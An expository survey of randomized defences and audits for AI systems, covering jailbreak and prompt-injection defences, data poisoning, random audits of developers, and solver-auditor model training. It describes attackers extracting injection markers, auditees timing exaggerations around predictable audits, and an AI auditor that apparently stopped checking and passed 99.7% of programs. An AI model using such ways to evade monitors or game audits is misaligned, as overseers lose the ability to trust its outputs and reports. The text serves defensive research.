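Recent tests suggest that random changes to a prompt offer limited protection on their own. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared several safeguards against natural-sounding jailbreaks, with 300 attempts for each. The attacks succeeded 74% of the time without a defence and 65% of the time against a defence that perturbs the prompt and combines the responses. A guard model trained to recognize harmful content reduced the rate to 3%. Perturbation probably helped, but much less than the guard model did. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tries to improve on such methods by repairing the prompt after disturbing it, and gives a theoretical analysis that covers smoothing defences in general.

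Randomness seems more useful for keeping a secret that the attacker would otherwise learn. Many systems put markers around untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, but an attacker who knows the markers can imitate them. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposed picking the markers at random for each request. But the original method picks them from a fixed pool, so a leaked marker can help the attacker later, much as past choices reveal the reused noise in follow-the-perturbed-leader.

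Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the fixed pool of markers with a new pair for every request. In tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one attack's success rate fell from 88% to 38%. Another attack, which had extracted markers from the fixed pool in 47% of attempts, extracted none of the new ones. At a 38% success rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would still succeed at least once 91% of the time.

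*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) presents HARD, a system that revises its own defences in response to attacks. Against fixed sets of attacks, its best version let through 15.4% of direct prompt injections and 1.0% of indirect ones, compared with 41.0% and 12.8% for a handcrafted defence. Unlike a fixed filter, such a system can correct a weakness after an attack has exposed it. But if the revisions follow deterministically from past attacks, an attacker with a copy of the system can predict them, just as an adversary can predict the choices of follow-the-leader.

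*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model and adjusted its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A deterministic filter, written in ordinary program code, checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

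This doesn't contradict the theorem that an adversary can beat every deterministic rule, because in the theorem the adversary can assign a loss to whatever action the rule picks. Here the loss depends on whether a response contains the secret, which is exactly what the filter checks. If the filter detects every form the secret could take, an attacker who knows how it works still can't get the secret past it. The defender therefore has to know in advance what to block, which is possible for a password but much harder for harmful advice, because it can take so many forms.

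## Models of random auditing for AI systems and their developers

Suppose an AI developer has carried out 50 training runs, ten of which broke a safety rule, and an outside auditor has time to examine five. If the developer knows in advance which five the auditor will pick, it can keep its violations among the other 45, and the auditor finds nothing. If the auditor draws the five at random after the runs are finished, the chance of picking at least one violation is

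$$1-\frac{\binom{40}{5}}{\binom{50}{5}}=1-\frac{658{,}008}{2{,}118{,}760}\approx0.69$$

The auditor does the same amount of work in both cases. A random sample this small is likely to reveal widespread violations but unlikely to reveal rare ones. With 20 violations, the chance of finding at least one is 93%, but with one violation it is only 10%.

Auditors also overlook violations. If they recognize a violation in only 80% of the examinations that cover it, the 69% falls to 59%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an auditor examines eight of a company's 20 data-protection controls and recognizes a deficient one 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of catching a given deficiency in one audit and a 69% chance over three yearly audits.

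The three-year figure assumes that the auditor draws a new random sample of eight controls each year. If the auditor always examines the same eight, deficiencies in the other 12 are never found. The figure also assumes that examining a deficient control again gives a new 80% chance of finding the deficiency, which is wrong if the auditor's method can't detect that kind of deficiency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends better detection over more auditors. In its formula the two are interchangeable, since perfect detection with eight controls and 80% detection with ten both give a 40% chance of finding a given deficiency. The advice therefore depends on better detection costing less, as it may when software does the checking.

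### Committing to an audit probability

Random audits can also deter violations. Suppose a developer gains 1 from each violating run that goes undetected and loses 9 from each one the auditor finds. As in the inspection game, the developer is indifferent between violating and complying at an audit probability of 10%, which here means auditing five of the 50 runs.

| Runs audited | Audit probability | Expected payoff of each violation | Most profitable number of violations |
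|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 0.2 | 50 |
| 5 | 10% | 0 | any |
| 6 | 12% | −0.2 | 0 |

Two extra audits change a profit-maximizing developer's best choice from always breaking the rule to never breaking it. This works only if the developer knows the auditor's policy and the auditor keeps to it even when audits find nothing. The situation is therefore a Stackelberg game, like the airport patrols.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that an inspector who commits to an inspection probability doesn't need to inspect more often. The probability is the same as in the equilibrium without commitment, but the other side now complies instead of sometimes violating. At exactly 10%, the developer is indifferent between complying and violating, but an inspector can make complying the better choice by raising the probability slightly.

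Commitment works less well if the inspector has a fixed number of visits. For one visit in 12 months, a single possible violation and the same payoffs as before, the formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* gives an inspection probability of 1/21 in the first month, rising to 1/11 when two months remain. The developer complies until the visit has taken place, then breaks the rule without risk. There is an 11/21 (52%) chance that the visit comes before the last month. An inspector who instead visits each month with an independent probability of 11% deters the violation all year. This takes 1.3 visits a year on average, and the inspector must be able to pay for more in some years.

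Deterrence also depends on how likely the developer thinks an audit is. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that when inspection is hidden, people respond to the audit probability they expect, which may be lower than the real one. If the real probability is 12% but a developer believes it is 5%, the developer expects to gain 0.5 from each violation. An auditor therefore has a reason to publish the probability, though not the outcome of the random draw.

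### Audits of many claimants

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that audits claims for benefits or credit. In one example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. Someone entitled to 1 can claim 2, but pays a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes the lie. If the agency audits claims of 2 with probability $p$, lying yields $2-4p$ on average and honesty yields 1, so everyone in the lower group lies when $p$ is below 25% and nobody does when it is above.

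The agency's payoff, which includes the cost of audits, jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.88 as the audit probability passes the 25% threshold. It is 0.24 at an audit probability of 24% and 1.87 at 26%. Auditing slightly too often therefore barely reduces the payoff, while auditing slightly too rarely reduces it by about 1.6. An agency that can only estimate the gains from lying should set its audit probability well above its best guess of the threshold. There is no exact optimum, because the agency can always improve on a probability above 25% by moving closer to 25%, but at 25% itself all the applicants in the lower group may lie.

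Das and colleagues also find that the agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit probabilities after seeing the claims, as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. A higher penalty never hurts the agency, because doubling the penalty lets it halve the audit probability with the same effect. If the mix of applicants is unknown and changes from round to round, the agency can use a version of Exp3 to choose among audit policies, with regret that grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$.

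The model could describe developers who understate the danger of their systems, but it would need changes. Das and colleagues assume a very large number of applicants and audits that never err, whereas only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and auditors may find their violations hard to recognize. The best policy in the model also tolerates some lies when audits are expensive. That may be sensible for small overpayments, but not for a false report about a dangerous system.

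### A proposal for training, evaluation and deployment

Kim and colleagues propose using Stackelberg security games at three stages of an AI system's life. The defender is whoever oversees the system, and the attacker may be a malicious person or the worst possible failure.

During training, the attacker corrupts part of the data, such as the human judgements that teach a model which answers people prefer. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1–5% of these judgements changed a model's behaviour, and other work in which about 250 harmful documents were enough to corrupt an earlier stage of training, regardless of the model's size. They suggest that the developer commit to a random policy for rechecking data. If it rechecked only new contributors, for example, an attacker could behave well until the checks stopped.

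Random checks alone would work poorly against 250 harmful documents in a collection of 100 million. A reviewer who reads 100,000 documents at random has a 22% chance of seeing at least one of them. Reading a million raises the chance to 92%, but the reviewer would still miss nearly all of them. Kim and colleagues therefore also want to direct audits towards the data with the most influence on the model.

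At the evaluation stage, the defender divides reviewers among areas such as programming, medicine and law. Errors may be more common in programming but do more harm in medicine, so the areas differ in value, as airport terminals do. The solution to the game determines how much effort each area gets, and the reviewers then test the model in their areas with the usual methods, such as jailbreak attempts.

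A company deploying AI has several models that differ in ability, reliability and cost, and must decide which one handles each task. An attacker would look for tasks the company has left to a weaker model.

This is a proposal without experiments, and Kim and colleagues list many difficulties:

- To set the payoffs for data audits, the defender must estimate how much harm each corrupted item would do, even though the data are noisy, contributors may collude and the data change over time.
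- Attackers see only part of the audit policy, and the standard model may assume a stronger attacker than the real one.
- Evaluation should reflect rare, severe harms instead of average error, but nobody has a unified way to model human reviewers, weaker AI models and automatic tests, which all make different mistakes.
- Many tasks consist of several connected steps, so they don't divide neatly into separate targets.
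- There are few records of real attacks from which to learn how attackers behave.
- In deployment, the defender has to learn each model's weaknesses while using it, and some failures appear late or only when models interact.

Calculating the right patrol probabilities for an airport requires a list of its terminals and a rough estimate of the damage an attack on each would do. AI developers don't know all the ways their systems could fail or how much harm each failure would cause, so they can't reliably calculate audit probabilities this way. The deterrence argument also doesn't apply to accidental failures, because raising the audit probability doesn't make a programming error less likely. Auditors can still use random checks to find accidental failures and estimate how common they are.

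### Hidden reviews of a model's answers

Agarwal and colleagues study a setting in which the auditor is an AI model. One model, the solver, writes a program or declines to answer. A second model, the auditor, either writes a test meant to expose an error or lets the program pass. Training rewards both models, so each adapts to the other.

In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, one fixed set of rewards produced the problem the inspection game predicts. The auditor stopped checking as correct programs became more common, and partway through training it let 99.7% of programs pass. The researchers then tried a controller that switches between eight sets of rewards based on results. The share of tasks the solver answered wrongly fell from 62% to 29%, compared with about 60% under the best alternative. On a separate benchmark, this solver answered 57% of tasks wrongly, compared with 84% for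 one trained with a simple fixed reward, but it also declined to answer more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run, on a small model with seven billion parameters.

These experiments tested changing rewards, not random audits. Agarwal and colleagues propose random review separately, with a short analysis but no experiment. The solver submits an answer, and the auditor may flag it as wrong. A more reliable and more expensive judge, such as a human expert, reviews every flagged answer and a random fraction of the rest. The system chooses which unflagged answers to review only after the solver's answer and the auditor's decision are fixed, and it hides the choice from both models. The auditor therefore can't hide all of the solver's errors by never flagging anything.

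Random review deters wrong answers only if its penalties outweigh whatever else in training rewards them, such as human raters' preference for confident answers. Let $b$ be that other reward and $G$ the penalty when the judge rejects an answer. The judge sees a wrong answer with probability $q_w$ and a right one with probability $q_r$, and rejects them with probabilities $d$ and $f$. If we ignore random noise in the solver's own behaviour, wrong answers don't pay when

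$$G\,(q_w d-q_r f)>b$$

For example, let $b=1$ and $G=20$, and suppose the judge rejects 80% of the wrong answers it sees and 10% of the right ones:

| What the auditor flags | Share of unflagged answers reviewed | Left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 0.7 |
| Nothing | 10% | 1.4 |
| Half the wrong answers, 5% of the right ones | 5% | 8.2 |
| No wrong answers, half the right ones | 5% | −0.25 |

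With an inactive auditor, a 5% review rate is too low and a 10% rate is enough. With a competent auditor, even 5% is more than enough. In the last row, the auditor sends so many right answers to an imperfect judge that the solver loses more by being right than by being wrong. Random review therefore limits the damage from an inactive auditor but doesn't protect against one that flags too many right answers.

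The random draw also lets the developer estimate how many errors get past the auditor. Suppose 900 answers are unflagged, and the judge reviews a random 10% of them and rejects nine. Multiplying those nine rejections by ten gives an estimate of 90 if the judge had reviewed all 900. Exp3 estimates unseen losses in the same way. The estimate doesn't depend on the audits deterring anyone, but the judge's mistakes carry over into it.

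### Companies that report on themselves

Some laws require companies to report on their systems regularly. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a figure 12 times, for instance the share of its decisions that meet some standard. An auditor checks four of the reports. The company exaggerates by five percentage points whenever it expects no audit. Burnat and Davidson ran each case 30 times:

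| What the company knows | When it exaggerates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which four rounds the auditor drew | In the other eight rounds | Never caught |
| Only that the auditor will draw four rounds | In all 12 rounds | Always caught, on average 1.3 rounds after the first |
| The same, but it guesses the four rounds | In the eight rounds outside its guess | Always caught, on average 2.1 rounds after the first |

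A random schedule is useless if the company sees it in advance. If the schedule stays secret, the company in the last row escapes only by guessing all four rounds correctly, which has a probability of one in 495.

Another policy in the benchmark starts with two scheduled audits and checks every later round if they reveal a suspicious gap. Like any deterministic rule, this policy is predictable. A company that knows the two dates reports honestly on those dates, so the extra audits never begin.

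Auditing every round isn't enough either, because the auditor must also control the quality of the evidence. When a company reports a figure near 50% based on 1,000 cases, the auditor's test treats a gap above 3.1 points as suspicious. If the company uses only 100 cases, the limit rises to 9.8 points, and the five-point exaggeration passes every time. A rule that flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases would catch this at the first audit, though it would also flag a company that really does have few cases.

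More audits also produce more false alarms. If each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest company, four audits have about a 19% chance of doing so at least once. A stricter test lowers this to about 5% but takes longer to detect companies whose exaggerations vary from round to round.

The companies in Burnat and Davidson's benchmark follow fixed instructions and have no profits or penalties, so it shows what an auditor could detect, but not whether audits would deter companies. The benchmark's numbers aren't estimates of how real companies behave. Burnat and Davidson chose several of them so that each kind of manipulation would have a visible effect.

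### Losses that nobody can recover

The regret bounds for Hedge and similar rules assume a long game in which no single loss matters much. This doesn't hold if one loss ends the game. A safeguard that fails with a probability of 0.1% per round sounds reliable, but over 1,000 independent rounds the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx0.63$$

Random audits have limits as a deterrent. An audit of a finished training run can lead to a fine, but it can't undo the harm if somebody has already used the model to cause a disaster. Fines also have a ceiling, since a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a violation is worth $1 billion, and a company that is caught loses that gain and pays a fine of at most $250 million. The audit probability then has to exceed 80% to deter the violation, so random auditing reduces the number of audits only slightly compared with checking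 everything.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the usual sum of losses with a product of payoffs. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, in that round, so the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the game. A learning agent can ask a mentor what to do before it acts, and its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the game minus its own. The *total* regret has to approach zero as the game gets longer, which is far more demanding than the usual requirement that average regret approach zero. The agent should also need the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds.

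Their first theorem is that no agent can achieve both in general. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common kinds of situation, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one, and learning about one kind reveals nothing about the others. An agent that acts a million times but asks the mentor only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 of them, and chooses the risky action in about 45% of all rounds. If each risky action has a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding one, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Randomizing doesn't help, because the agent doesn't know which action is safe.

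The second theorem gives conditions under which asking for help works:

- The mentor is almost always safe. (If not, the agent may match the mentor and still cause a catastrophe.)
- An action that the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in ordinary online learning, for example one with a finite Littlestone dimension.

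The algorithm runs Hedge over the possible policies and queries the mentor at random times to find out which policies are accurate. It also queries the mentor whenever the situation is too different from those in which the mentor recommended the action the agent is about to take. Random choice helps the agent learn, and Hedge limits how many mistakes it makes. The protection against catastrophe comes from the queries in unfamiliar situations, which limit how dangerous each mistake can be.

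The guarantee is weak when describing a situation takes many numbers. If one number is enough, over a million rounds the agent asks on the order of 100,000 questions and has a regret of about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten numbers, it asks about 720,000 questions and has a regret of about 0.5. Describing the real situations an AI system faces is likely to take far more than ten.

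*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn high rewards and whose actions permanently change their situation. In the paper's example, one of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent without help can't know which is which, and trying one may be an irreversible mistake. The paper proves that, if the agent has a mentor and similar assumptions hold, both the regret and the number of questions can grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

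### The case for predictable safeguards

An auditor who can check everything has no reason to choose at random. A developer with 50 training runs can't hide a violation in an unexamined run if the auditor examines all 50. Likewise, a filter that blocks every possible form of a password doesn't need randomization. Full coverage also makes sense when the harm would be irreversible. It is most practical when software can do the checking. An auditor can combine it with random sampling for more expensive work, for instance by scanning every log automatically and having experts study a random few in depth. The automatic checks still need good evidence, as the example of the company with 100 cases shows.

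Predictable tests are easier to reproduce. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of a large pool of test questions, and an evaluator gives each model its own random sample of 100. The measured failure rates will typically differ by about four percentage points by chance. A fixed public test avoids this, but a developer can train a model to pass it. The evaluator can instead draw one new random sample, give it to both models and publish it afterwards. Others can then repeat the test exactly, though the next evaluation will need a new sample.

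Any method that audits only some developers, including random selection, can catch one developer and miss another that broke the same rule. This may seem unfair, but a draw with equal probabilities at least gives every developer the same risk of being audited, and it prevents officials from sparing friends or targeting critics. In a simple setting where claims are either accepted or rejected, Das and colleagues find that auditing all accepted claims with the same probability minimizes the incentive to lie. But in their more general model, the best policy usually audits larger claims more often, so equal treatment and efficient deterrence can conflict.

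Companies need to know what the law expects of them. Random audits allow this if the rules and penalties are fixed and public, and only the choice of what to check is random. The timing can be public too. The Indian data-protection rules that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses require certain companies to have an independent audit every year, and the auditor can still choose at random which controls to examine. A rule that let a random draw decide whether a developer may release a model would be much harder to defend.

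### A public probability and a verifiable draw

An auditor who publishes an audit probability of 12% must be able to show that the draws really follow it. Otherwise the auditor could save money by checking less, or pick on one company and call it chance. *Recursive Inspection Games* imagines a "roulette wheel" that decides on each inspection with a verifiable probability. Standard cryptography can do the same job. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file or number that doesn't reveal the original but shows if anyone changes it later. For the 50 training runs, the procedure could be:

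1. The developer numbers the runs and publishes a hash of each run's records.
2. The auditor picks a long secret number at random and publishes its hash.
3. A source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery, produces another number.
4. The auditor combines the two numbers by a published formula, which selects the runs to examine.
5. After the audit, the auditor reveals the secret number, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

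The developer can't alter the records to suit the draw because their hashes are already public, and the auditor can't steer the draw because the secret number was fixed before the lottery. If all the runs are finished, the auditor could do without the secret number and choose runs by the lottery alone. When the audits concern future behaviour, as with the 12 reports, the auditor has to keep the secret number hidden until the last round, because it works like a random seed and anyone who had it could work out every remaining audit date.

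This procedure makes the probability public and lets others check the choice, which addresses much of the concern about fairness and legal certainty. It can't show that the developer's list is complete. If the developer carried out 60 runs and listed 50, the other ten have no chance of being drawn. Finding them requires other evidence, such as records of computer use or reports from employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, acknowledges that many of its recommendations depend on or benefit strongly from whistleblower protection, detailed transparency requirements and clear rules on liability.
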